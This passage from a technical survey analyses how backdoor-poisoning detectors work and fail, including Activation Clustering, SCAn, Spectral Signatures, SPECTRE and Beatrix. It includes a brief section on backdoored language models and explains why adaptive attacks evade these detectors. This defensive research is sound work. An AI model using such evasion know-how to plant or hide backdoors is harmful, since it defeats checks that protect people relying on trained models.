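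A feature that detects the trigger may have little influence on the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching backdoors with sparse autoencoders, which break a representation down into many features that are each active only occasionally. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But removing the features found in the attention and MLP components, the two main parts of each layer, rarely stopped the switch, and activating them rarely caused it. Features in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, had more effect. Removing them could suppress the switch, and activating some of them could cause it without the trigger.

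## Cluster sizes and tests for two groups

A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't train a probe, but can check whether a class divides into two groups. If one group is much smaller, it may be the poison, because attackers usually poison only a small part of a class.

### Activation Clustering and the size rule

In Activation Clustering, Chen and colleagues reduce the activations of one class to ten numbers per example with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. They then split the examples into two clusters with k-means. They propose two ways to judge the split besides the silhouette score. The first is to compare the sizes of the clusters and treat the smaller one as poison if it is small enough. The second is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and see how the new network classifies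 the removed examples.

On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, k-means put 99.97% of the examples in the right cluster. The same procedure on raw pixels clustered only 58.6% correctly.

The size comparison relies on clean classes dividing more evenly than poisoned ones. In the ten classes for which Chen and colleagues reported silhouettes, the smaller cluster held 9% to 29% of each poisoned class and 30% to 47% of each clean one. They left the cutoff to the defender, who should base it on the largest share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned.

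A common rule, used by Qi and colleagues, is to flag any cluster that holds less than 35% of its class. On Chen and colleagues' figures, this rule flags all ten poisoned classes but also two clean ones, the digit 4 and the merged "7+" class, which both split 30/70. A cutoff between 29% and 30% would separate the poisoned classes from the clean ones without error, but that gap is too narrow for a defender to rely on. The rule also can't flag a cluster of poison that makes up 35% or more of the class.

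The documentation page *training filtering*, from the TrojanZoo toolkit, lists three other rules. The first flags the smallest cluster whatever its size, so it wrongly flags examples in every clean class. The second applies the size cutoff only when the clusters fit the data well, and the third flags clusters that lie far from the centre of their own class.

In the retraining check, Chen and colleagues count the removed examples that the new network assigns to their given label, then divide by the number it assigns to the most common other class. Clean examples should mostly keep their label, while poisoned ones should mostly be assigned to their original class because the new network has not learned the trigger. By default, a cluster is classified as poisoned if its ratio is below 1. This classified all twenty cases correctly, since no poisoned cluster had a ratio above 0.13 and no clean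 one had a ratio below 3.5. Some of the ratios don't match the percentages published beside them, but the percentages lead to the same classifications.

The check needs another training run, and it works only if k-means has isolated the poison. If k-means splits the class roughly in half, about half of the poison stays in the training data, and the new network will probably learn the backdoor again. It would then assign the removed poisoned examples to the target class, as it would clean ones. Clean-label poison should also pass the check, because its images have plausible labels.

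### When k-means finds the poison

K-means favours the split that most reduces the squared distances to the cluster means. Suppose one cluster contains a fraction p of the class, and the two cluster means are a distance m apart. The class mean is then (1 − p)m from the first cluster mean and pm from the second. Using two means instead of one therefore reduces the squared distance per example by

p(1 − p)²m² + (1 − p)p²m² = p(1 − p)m²

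In a poisoned class, two splits compete:

- Separating the poison from the clean examples gives p = ε and m = ‖Δ‖, so the reduction is ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖².
- Cutting the clean examples in half along their widest direction gives p = ½. If they are Gaussian, the mean of each half is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations from the centre, so m is about 1.6√λ₁ and the reduction is (2/π)λ₁, or 0.64λ₁.

K-means should therefore isolate the poison when

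ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > (2/π)λ₁

Otherwise k-means cuts the class roughly in half, with poison on both sides, and the size rule flags nothing. This assumes that Δ is perpendicular to the widest direction and that k-means finds the better of the two splits. In practice, k-means starts from arbitrary positions and can settle on the worse split.

The bird class from the spectral-signature experiments gives a case on each side. The largest clean variance was about 285, and ‖Δ‖² was about 4,600 with 500 airplanes added to 5,000 birds. In the second row, the shift is assumed to be equally long with only 125 airplanes.

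| Airplanes added | Poisoned share of the class | Reduction from isolating the poison | Reduction from halving the class | Expected split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | 384 | 181 | 9/91 |
| 125 | 2.4% | 110 | 181 | About 50/50 |

This condition is similar to the one for the top singular direction, which requires ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to exceed λ₁ − λ_Δ, where λ_Δ is the clean variance along Δ. When λ_Δ is small, the k-means condition is easier to meet, because halving a Gaussian removes only 64% of the variance in the direction being split, while separating the poison removes all the variance the poison added. K-means can therefore isolate some poison that the top singular direction misses.

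The condition uses the variances of the data that k-means receives, and ICA normally rescales its components so that each has a variance of 1 across clean and poisoned examples together. K-means then isolates the poison only if the poison accounts for more than 64% of the variance along its own direction. In the two-group model, this requires a Mahalanobis length D of about 3.7 when 15% of the class is poisoned, and about 7.9 when 2.9% is. Chen and colleagues poisoned at least 10% of each target class, which made their task much easier than the CIFAR-10 case. BackdoorBench, a collection of attacks and defences for comparison, instead uses principal components, which normally keep their original variances.

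### SCAn: a likelihood-ratio test for two groups

Tang and colleagues proposed a detector called SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer). It assumes that each representation is the sum of an identity, shared by every example of a class, and a variation, such as pose or lighting, which has the same distribution in every class. A poisoned class should then stand out because it contains two identities.

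1. Estimate the covariance of the variation, Σ, from clean examples of all classes.
2. Divide each suspect class into two groups by repeatedly reassigning its examples.
3. Compute a statistic J that measures how much better two groups fit the class than one.
4. Flag the classes whose J is unusually high compared with the other classes.

J is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under two Gaussians with covariance Σ divided by its probability under one such Gaussian. This simplifies to the examples' total squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean, minus their total squared Mahalanobis distance from their own group's mean.

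Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, showed that for the true groups in a class of n examples this equals

J = nε(1 − ε)D²

This is the k-means reduction again, measured after whitening and summed over the class. Step 2 is also essentially k-means in whitened space, because it assigns each example to the group whose mean is closer in Mahalanobis distance. Splitting a clean Gaussian class in half therefore gives a J of about 0.64n, and SCAn can isolate the poison only if ε(1 − ε)D² is larger than 0.64.

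When 2.9% of the class is poisoned, D must be at least 4.7 for SCAn, compared with 7.9 for k-means after ICA. SCAn's minimum is lower because the clean data keep the poison from inflating Σ. With D = 6, the airplane class would have a J of about 5,200, compared with about 3,200 for a clean class of 5,000. With D = 3, splitting the class into its true groups would give a J of only 1,300, so SCAn would cut the class in half instead, and the class's J would look normal.

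Even clean classes have a large J, so SCAn compares each class with the others. It divides the distance between each class's J and the median J by the median of these distances, then scales the result by a constant to make it comparable to a number of standard deviations. Tang and colleagues flag a class when the result exceeds e², about 7.4. Qi and colleagues used a threshold of e, about 2.7, which flags more classes, both clean and poisoned.

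This comparison fails if half or more of the classes are poisoned. It also can't work with only two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, because both are always equally far from the median and score 0.67. When Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on dogs and fish, they compared the raw values of J.

Tang and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and used 1,000 clean images to estimate Σ. For each attack, they trained 1,376 poisoned networks on GTSRB and 320 on CIFAR-10. They designed one attack, TaCT, to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean examples. The table gives the share of clean classes that each method flagged when it caught 95% of the poisoned ones. For Activation Clustering, they used the silhouette score instead of the size rule.

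| Dataset | Attack | SCAn | Activation Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB | TaCT | 0.15% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 0% | 21.1% |

SCAn did much better against TaCT, but these attacks used a lot of poison. The CIFAR-10 version used 1,000 poisoned images, which is about 17% of the target class if they were added to 5,000 clean ones. The traffic-sign version used 800, and the average class has only about 900 clean images. At a poison fraction of 17%, SCAn can isolate the poison when D is about 2.1.

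The clean set can be small. SCAn still worked on TaCT when clean images made up only 0.3% of the dataset, and when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were contaminated. More backdoors require more clean data. With a clean set of 1%, SCAn began to miss classes once the training data contained eight or more triggers with different target classes.

SCAn can also screen inputs one at a time after training, but Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images to become reliable. Ma and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, since an attacker could get past a login system dozens of times before SCAn detected the attack.

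### What Beatrix found about SCAn's assumptions

Ma and colleagues tested SCAn on a "dynamic" attack, in which each image has its own trigger. On traffic signs, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 96.2% for ordinary triggers to 36.9%. The precision and recall behind these scores imply the following counts:

| Triggers | Target classes found | Clean classes falsely flagged |
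|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 165 of 172 | 6 of 7,224 |
| Dynamic | 19 of 43 | 41 of 1,806 |

They blame three features of SCAn: it detects only differences in the mean, it assumes Gaussian groups with the same covariance, and its statistic depends on how much of the class is poisoned. This last dependence can be seen in the formula for J.

For the second, they report that about 60% of the individual features failed a test of normality. That is weak evidence by itself because, with a large sample, such tests can reject normality even when the distribution is only slightly non-Gaussian. An experiment with their own detector, Beatrix, is more informative. Beatrix uses products of pairs of activations, so it can detect a difference in covariance even when the means are equal. It then compares the two groups with a kernel test, which assumes no particular distribution.

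On the dynamic attack, Beatrix reached an F1 score of 91.1% on traffic signs and 90.9% on CIFAR-10. When Ma and colleagues replaced the kernel test with a Mahalanobis distance, the scores fell to 75.0% and 15.4%. The CIFAR-10 result comes from only ten poisoned networks. The Mahalanobis distance's Gaussian assumption may not be the only cause of the drop, since a covariance matrix for so many products is very hard to estimate.

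The dynamic attacker also controls how the network trains, so these results may not apply to an attacker who can only add data. When Qi and colleagues ran this kind of attack on CIFAR-10 by poisoning the data alone, SCAn removed 62.9% of the poisoned images.

### Clean classes with natural subgroups

The formulas for k-means and SCAn apply to any subgroup, poisoned or not. As with the top singular direction, a large natural subgroup can outweigh a small amount of poison even if the subgroup's shift is much shorter. If k-means isolates a natural subgroup, the size rule flags that clean data when it makes up less than 35% of the class and flags nothing when it is larger, even if the class also contains poison.

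Chen and colleagues tested this with the merged "7+" class. K-means split the clean version 30/70, roughly as it would by isolating one of the three digits. After they poisoned the class with 4s, 5s and 6s, k-means instead separated the poison with 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that the network never had to distinguish 7s, 8s and 9s from one another, but did have to distinguish them from 4s, 5s and 6s. The poison's activations stayed close to those of its original classes. The poison made up 15% of the class, so the test doesn't show whether k-means would separate much smaller amounts.

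False alarms were common in some of Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. With 300 poisoned images from the Blend attack, the 35% rule removed 85.3% of the poison but also 16.1% of the clean images, or about 8,000. A clean class can lose at most 1,750 images under this rule, so the rule must have flagged at least four clean classes in at least one of the three training runs. In networks trained without poison, the rule removed nothing. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, it removed none of the poison from four attacks but did remove 2.4% to 3.2% of the clean images.

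Natural subgroups affect SCAn differently because it compares classes. If one class divides into equal halves with a D of 3, its J is as high as that of a class with 2.9% poison and a D of 8.9, so SCAn may flag it. If many classes have subgroups, the median J and its spread both rise, and a poisoned class becomes harder to detect. Tang and colleagues' assumption of shared variation is plausible for faces, since every person can smile or turn their head, but less so for a class as varied as "warning signs".

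Retraining can rule out some of these false alarms. When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller cluster from the clean "7+" class and retrained, the new network still assigned 62% of the removed digits to "7+", so the class passed the check. A natural subgroup might still fail the check if it looks more like another class than like the rest of its own class.

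## Why the measures disagree on the same representations

Suppose a target class has 5,000 clean and 150 poisoned examples, each represented by 64 numbers. Both groups are Gaussian, with the same standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of the other 63, and the same covariance. The mean of the poisoned examples differs from the clean mean by 6 in one of those 63 directions.

The two-group formulas imply that a linear probe would separate the groups in this class almost perfectly, while the top singular direction would rank the poisoned examples no better than chance. The table also includes another attack on the same class, which instead shifts the mean by 25 in the wide direction.

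| Measure | Shift of 6 in a narrow direction | Shift of 25 in the wide direction |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette of the true groups | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| AUROC along the top singular direction | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of each example's Mahalanobis distance | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| AUROC of the best linear probe | above 0.999 | 0.96 |
| k-means split | about 50/50 | about 50/50 |

The wide shift is easier to see with the silhouette and the top singular direction, while the narrow shift is easier to see with the Mahalanobis distance and the probe. All four results are correct, because the wide shift is about four times as long in ordinary units but is only 2.5 clean standard deviations, compared with 6 for the narrow shift.

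Whitening with the clean covariance makes the top singular direction better at separating poisoned from clean examples for the narrow shift, but worse for the wide shift. The variance along the narrow shift becomes about 2.0, compared with 1 in every other direction, so the AUROC rises from 0.50 to above 0.999. For the wide shift, the poison raises the whitened variance only to about 1.18. In a sample of this size, an ordinary direction can show that much variance by chance, so the top direction would be partly wrong and the AUROC would fall from 0.92 to roughly 0.8.

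### What each measure responds to

Each measure compares the shift with a different property of the clean data.

| Measure | What it compares | Narrow shift | Wide shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette of the true groups | ‖Δ‖² with tr(Σ) | 36 and 163 | 625 and 163 |
| Top singular direction | ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² with λ₁ | 1.0 and 100 | 18 and 100 |
| k-means split | ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² with 0.64λ₁ | 1.0 and 64 | 18 and 64 |
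| Mahalanobis distance of one example | D² with √d | 36 and 8 | 6.25 and 8 |
| SCAn | ε(1 − ε)D² with 0.64 | 1.0 and 0.64 | 0.18 and 0.64 |
| Best linear probe | D alone | 6 | 2.5 |

The wide shift falls short of λ₁ but still shows up along the top singular direction, because it already lies along it.

If attacks target the same class with the same amount of poison, the measures that use ‖Δ‖² should usually agree with each other on how to rank them, and so should the measures that use D. Measures from different families can disagree completely, depending on whether the poison shifts the representations in a wide or a narrow direction.

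The measures often agree in practice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others, so the names resembled backdoor triggers. They compared the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor, which scores an example by how isolated it is relative to its nearest neighbours. The two detectors' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

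Much of that correlation probably comes from differences between tasks, because most detectors did well on arithmetic and many did poorly on other questions. Within a single task, detectors could differ substantially. The table gives AUROCs averaged over layers. The quantum-entropy score, which SPECTRE uses, also had access to the unlabelled test data here.

| Model and task | Mahalanobis | Local outlier factor | Quantum entropy |
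|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, modular addition | 0.867 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, hemisphere of a city | 0.812 | 0.732 | 0.892 |

Johnston and colleagues also divided ‖Δ‖² by the total variance, much as the silhouette does. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The ratio for the narrow shift is 0.22, so a detector probably won't do badly on it, even though its silhouette is only 0.06.

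### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues published the most useful comparison on backdoored image classifiers. They ran eight attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images in the target class, and averaged the results over three training runs. The table shows the silhouette of the true clean and poisoned groups and the percentage of poisoned images that each detector removed. BadNet uses a patch trigger, Blend uses a faint overlay, and CL is a clean-label attack. Qi and colleagues designed Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch to reduce separation.

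| Attack | Silhouette | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.47 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Dynamic | 0.44 | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 |
| CL | 0.40 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| ISSBA | 0.39 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| TaCT | 0.29 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blend | 0.26 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.11 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
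| Adaptive-Patch | 0.09 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The silhouette and Spectral Signatures rank the attacks in the same order, except that Dynamic and CL are swapped. Their Spearman rank correlation is 0.98 (1 means identical orders). The other detectors agree less with the silhouette, and much of their agreement comes from the two adaptive attacks, which are hard for all of them to detect.

| Detector | Rank correlation with the silhouette, eight attacks | Without the two adaptive attacks |
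|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Activation Clustering | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| SPECTRE | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| SCAn | 0.63 | 0.20 |

The two-group model predicts the close match between the silhouette and Spectral Signatures. The attacks have the same target class and the same fraction of poisoned examples in that class, and the clean airplane images probably vary in similar ways in each network. Both measures then depend mainly on ‖Δ‖.

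SPECTRE's 0.34 means very little because SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison from each of the six attacks, leaving hardly any difference to rank. SCAn's 0.20 reflects larger disagreements. For example, TaCT and Blend have similar silhouettes, but SCAn removed all of the poison from TaCT and none from Blend.

Qi and colleagues reported the better of two results for each detector, so two figures in one row can come from different networks. They don't specify which networks the silhouettes came from. This makes small differences between columns hard to interpret, but a difference in networks is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0% against 100%.

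### Differences that come from the geometry

To show that two measures score examples differently, a researcher has to compare them under the same decision rule. The CIFAR-10 experiments with Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE come close to this. Spectral Signatures deletes the 225 highest-scoring images from every class, and SPECTRE deletes 225 from one class. When SPECTRE picks the class that contains the poison, both methods delete the same number of images from it. For Blend, Spectral Signatures found about 81 of the 150 poisoned images and SPECTRE found about 145. The number of deletions can't explain that gap, so SPECTRE's whitened score must have ranked the poison higher.

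Hayase and colleagues gave clustering the same deletion budget. They also used an oracle that always picked the k-means cluster with the larger share of poison, then deleted images from that cluster at random, so a bad rule for choosing between clusters could not hurt the method. The table shows how many poisoned images each method removed.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Top singular direction | Clustering with oracle | SPECTRE |
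|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One-way pixel | 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One-way periodic pattern | 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Clean-label (ℓ2) | 250 | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Clean-label (GAN) | 250 | 47 | 78 | 250 |

Deleting images from the class at random would remove about 68 of 500 poisoned images, or about 18 of 250. Clustering always removed more, but usually not enough to disable the backdoor. It did better than the top singular direction on the periodic and GAN attacks and worse on the other three. These differences are real because every method worked on the same class with the same budget.

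If k-means splits a class in half and all the poison falls in one half, deleting images at random from that half removes about 36 of the 250 poisoned images, twice as many as deleting the same number from the whole class. Deletion based on the clusters removed 54 with the one-way pixel attack, which suggests that the clusters contained only a little more information than which half held the poison.

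Geometry can also explain why ISSBA has a silhouette of 0.39 but Activation Clustering scores 0% on it. If the clean variance is spread over many directions, a silhouette of 0.39 corresponds to a ‖Δ‖² of about 3.4 times the total clean variance, tr(Σ). K-means needs a ‖Δ‖² of about 22 times λ₁ to isolate poison that makes up 2.9% of a class, so it would fail on ISSBA if tr(Σ) were less than about 6.7 times λ₁. BadNet has a higher silhouette, which lowers that limit to about 4.3 times λ₁. K-means could therefore isolate BadNet but miss ISSBA in a class where tr(Σ) is between the two limits.

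This explanation is approximate and assumes that k-means received the data with their original variances. It also doesn't fit TaCT, which has a lower silhouette than ISSBA, but clustering removed about a third of its poisoned examples.

### Differences that come from knowing the labels

In the example with the narrow shift, the representations stay the same while the observer's knowledge changes:

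| What the observer knows | Best available score in the example | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples are poisoned | Linear probe | above 0.999 |
| The clean mean and covariance | Mahalanobis distance of each example | 0.96 |
| Only the mixed class | Top singular direction | 0.50 |

An observer with the statistics used in the second row could do better if they had the whole class to examine. They could whiten it and use its top singular direction, which brings the AUROC back above 0.999. Someone who has to judge inputs one at a time can't do this, since a direction of excess variance appears only in a group of examples.

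The true groups in the example have a silhouette of 0.06, but the halves that k-means finds have one of about 0.30. The second value is well above Chen and colleagues' threshold for a poisoned class, but a clean version of the class would score the same.

The detectors in the CIFAR-10 comparison also had different amounts of information. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE used the true number of poisoned images to set how many images to remove, while Activation Clustering and SCAn had to infer whether a class contained any poison. The comparison therefore varies both the measure of separation and the information available to each method.

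A defender can't close the gap between a labelled and an unlabelled measure just by choosing a better cutoff.

### Differences that come from the decision rule

Activation Clustering and SCAn delete either a whole cluster or nothing, so their averages are misleading. Over three training runs, Activation Clustering removed an average of 33.3%, 33.1% and 30.6% of the poison from CL, TaCT and Dynamic. For each attack, it more likely removed nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two, rather than about a third each time. SCAn's 66.7% average for CL would then mean that it succeeded in two of the three runs.

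Qi and colleagues don't report the separate runs, but the attack success rates after retraining support this reading. Without a defence, CL succeeded 93.6% of the time. If the clean-up failed in two runs and succeeded completely in one, the average would be about 62%, and the published rate with Activation Clustering is 62.2%. The measure seems to have been close to its threshold, where small differences between training runs decided whether the clean-up worked.

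#### The reversal on traffic signs

In Qi and colleagues' experiments, SPECTRE was the best detector on CIFAR-10 and nearly the worst on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The table shows the percentage of poisoned examples each method removed.

| Attack | Poison rate | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.5% | 100.0 | 97.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
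| Dynamic | 0.3% | 96.2 | 75.9 | 84.8 | 0.0 |
| TaCT | 0.3% | 97.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Blend | 0.3% | 70.9 | 84.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.5% | 74.4 | 0.0 | 35.6 | 0.0 |

Spectral Signatures, which uses the top singular direction, may have done better than SPECTRE, which uses whitening, because the two methods delete images by different rules. Spectral Signatures deletes images from all 43 classes, so it always cleans the target class, but at a poison rate of 0.3% it also deleted 17.8% of the clean training data. SPECTRE deletes images from a single class, so it removes no poison if it chooses the wrong one.

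SPECTRE's zeros most likely occur because it chooses the wrong class to clean. For each class, the method deletes the most suspicious examples, estimates the covariance of the rest, whitens the whole class with this estimate and computes the average score. It then cleans the class with the highest average. In CIFAR-10, every class has 5,000 clean images, so the averages are fairly comparable, but in the standard GTSRB training set of about 39,000 images, the classes range from 210 to 2,250 images.

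A poison rate of 0.3% is about 118 images, so the rule would delete about 176 from each candidate class. A class of 210 would keep 34 images, far too few to estimate a covariance reliably in many dimensions. The deleted images could then look extreme whether or not they were poisoned, and a small clean class could receive the highest average.

The exact zeros also suggest that the examples were deleted from the wrong class, because even random deletion from the right class would remove at least 7% of the poison on average. This isn't conclusive, since an outlier score can do worse than chance in the right class, as the top singular direction did on some CIFAR-10 attacks.

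Small classes alone don't seem to make SPECTRE fail. On Imagenette, which has ten similarly sized classes of only about 950 images each, SPECTRE removed all the Blend poison, while Spectral Signatures removed 21.4%. Where SPECTRE does fail, uneven class sizes or a larger number of classes to choose from are more plausible causes.

SPECTRE removed only 0.1% of the clean GTSRB images, while a full quota of 176 would be about 0.45%, which suggests that something else went wrong as well. Qi and colleagues don't report which classes it selected or why it removed so few images. Rerunning it with the target class supplied would show whether the whitened score itself had failed.

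The results for Spectral Signatures are also hard to compare with those on CIFAR-10, because the share of the target class covered by its budget of 176 images depends heavily on which class is the target. Deleting that many images at random would remove about 7% of the poison if the target were the largest class, but about 54% if it were the smallest. The 43.0% for Adaptive-Blend could therefore be much better than chance or somewhat worse.

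#### How pooling the scores can hide a good ranking

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, ran two of these measures on the same networks. The experiments used a patch trigger and five training runs per setting, on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class set of chest X-rays. In one X-ray run with 5% poison, the singular-direction score had an AUROC of 0.941. But the 235 highest-scoring images included only 31.1% of the 235 poisoned ones, while clustering found all of them.

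The gap comes almost entirely from how the evaluation combined the classes. Tamang replaced each score with its percentile rank within its class, then pooled the ranks from all classes. Every class, including the clean one, therefore has a top 5%. The target class contained 1,449 images, so its top 5% was about 72. Even if all of these were poisoned, they would be only 31% of the 235 poisoned images, which matches the published figure.

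Pooling also limits the AUROC that a perfect ranking within the target class can reach. The next table gives this limit, calculated from the published class sizes.

| Dataset and poison rate | Class poison fraction | Published AUROC | Highest possible AUROC | Poison flagged by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| X-rays, 5% | 16.2% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% |
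| X-rays, 10% | 28.0% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33.3% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50.0% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.0% |

For the X-rays, the score's AUROC within the target class was at least 0.99 at all three poison rates, so the singular direction and clustering both indicated that the groups were well separated. For CIFAR-10, the published figures imply AUROCs of about 0.97, 0.94 and 0.58 within the target class.

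The last of these is a real failure of the score. In the same setting, Tamang found that the clustering rule also failed, flagging none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, although the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. The rule probably failed because half of the target class was poisoned, which is above its 35% limit.

Tamang does not explain why the singular-direction score fails, but the two-group model predicts the failure. When half the class is poisoned, the class mean lies exactly halfway between the groups. The score is the squared distance from that mean along the singular direction, so poisoned and clean examples receive the same scores on average, however far apart the groups are. Without squaring, the two groups' positions along that direction would have opposite signs and could still separate them almost perfectly.

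## How the layer, the training run and the chosen space change the result

Different measures can disagree on the same representations, and the representations themselves usually differ between published studies. Researchers choose different networks, layers and training procedures, and some replace the representations with another kind of vector. Each choice changes the shift Δ and the clean covariance Σ before anyone computes a score.

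### What changes with depth

Early layers mostly represent what the trigger looks like, and late layers represent its effect on the label. The first layer of ResNet-20 applies 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels across a 32 × 32 image and produces 16,384 numbers. A 3 × 3 trigger patch changes at most 400 of them, about 2.4%, and the others depend only on the rest of the image. The silhouette would therefore be low, although a linear probe could easily detect a patch that is always in the same place.

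Later layers combine information from wider areas. Before the final classifier, the network averages each of its 64 feature maps over all positions. The patch signal that remains is mostly what training made useful for choosing the label.

Comparing examples that share a label is also less informative in early layers. The network has not yet moved a triggered truck towards the airplanes, so poisoned and clean examples labelled "airplane" differ because most of the poisoned ones show something else. A measure that compares examples within a label could find separation even if the trigger had no effect. Comparing the same trucks with and without the patch would avoid this problem.

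The most useful depth also depends on the attack. In an "all-to-all" attack, the trigger moves each class to a different label, for example from class 3 to class 4, so the network has to use both the trigger and the image's original class to predict the label. For an all-to-all version of the BadNets patch attack, *FLARE* shows poisoned and clean examples separated in layers 6 and 10, but the separation fades in deeper layers. For an all-to-all version of WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a patch, most layers show little separation.

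Qi and colleagues, by contrast, used WaNet with a single target class, poisoned 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and found clear separation in the penultimate layer. The target labels may explain the difference, but so may the amount of poison in each class, since an all-to-all attack spreads it over every class. Both results come from t-SNE plots, which don't show how far apart the groups are in the original space.

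*TED++* (2025) shows a different pattern for the Trojan attack. It plots four layers of a ResNet-18 with UMAP, another method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In the first phase, poisoned and clean examples both lie well inside the region that clean examples of the class normally occupy. A defender who looked only at early layers would do well on the all-to-all patch attack but badly on Trojan.

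FLARE and TED++ both use many layers. FLARE collects abnormal activations from all hidden layers into one vector per example, then searches for a subspace in which the whole dataset divides into two clusters. It treats the more stable cluster as poison. TED++ checks layer by layer whether an example stays within the clean region. It reports that five clean examples per class are enough for near-perfect detection and an AUROC up to 14% higher than the next-best method's.

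### Choosing the layer by the result

Tran and colleagues point out that an ordinary ResNet has no layer designed to serve as a representation. They chose the second-to-last of their network's 15 residual units (blocks of layers) based on how much poison it let them remove. Choosing a layer this way requires knowing which images are poisoned.

Choosing the layer with the best result makes the method look better than it is. Suppose five layers work equally well, and their measured elimination rates are independent, each with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The highest measured rate will then exceed the true rate by about 3.5 points on average. Measurement errors tend to be similar in neighbouring layers, which reduces this bias. The bias was probably small for Tran and colleagues, because many of the later layers worked.

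The bias from picking the best layer is larger when the measure is noisy and there are many layers. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of a language model's 32 layers and tests it on 30 poisoned and 1,000 clean examples. Even if no layer separated the groups, the best of 32 independent AUROCs would average about 0.61.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of attacks and reporting results on another. They can also choose the layer with a rule that needs no poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues' text detector, for instance, uses the three layers that best separate the clean classes.

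DAN uses the most extreme distance over all layers, which avoids having to choose a layer but gives clean examples more chances to be flagged. If a cutoff rejected 5% of clean inputs at each of 12 layers, and the layers were independent, 46% of clean inputs would exceed it at one or more layers. The cutoff therefore has to be set for the maximum distance rather than for each layer separately.

### The size of the representation

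The penultimate layer has 64 numbers in ResNet-20, 512 in VGG-16 and 1,280 in MobileNet-V2. To see the effect of layer size alone, suppose the clean variance is 1 in every direction and the poison shifts the mean by 6. The class again has 5,000 clean examples and 150 poisoned ones.

| Measure | 64 directions | 512 directions | 1,280 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette of the true groups | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
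| AUROC of each example's Mahalanobis distance | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| AUROC along the top singular direction | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| AUROC of the best linear probe | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The added variation lowers the silhouette and the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC, and it would also hurt a probe fitted to limited data.

The top singular direction is also less robust than it appears in the table. With a shift of 3.5 instead of 6, its AUROC would be about 0.97 in 64 directions but little better than chance in 1,280, because random variation in other directions would hide the shift.

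In real networks, many of the 1,280 numbers may be correlated or nearly constant. The silhouette would then fall much less than in the table, because directions with little variance hardly affect ordinary distances. Their low variance would not limit their effect on the Mahalanobis distance, because whitening gives every direction equal weight.

Qi and colleagues ran their two adaptive attacks on all three networks. The table shows the percentage of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that the top-direction score removed.

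| Network | Size of representation | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 64 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 59.3 | 53.3 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 1,280 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Deleting the same number of images from the target class at random would remove about 4.4% of the poison. The score therefore did much better than chance on VGG-16 and slightly worse than chance on MobileNet-V2, with the same attacks and number of deletions. Network size alone can't explain the difference, because the middle-sized network gave the best results. The networks evidently differ in Δ, in Σ or in both.

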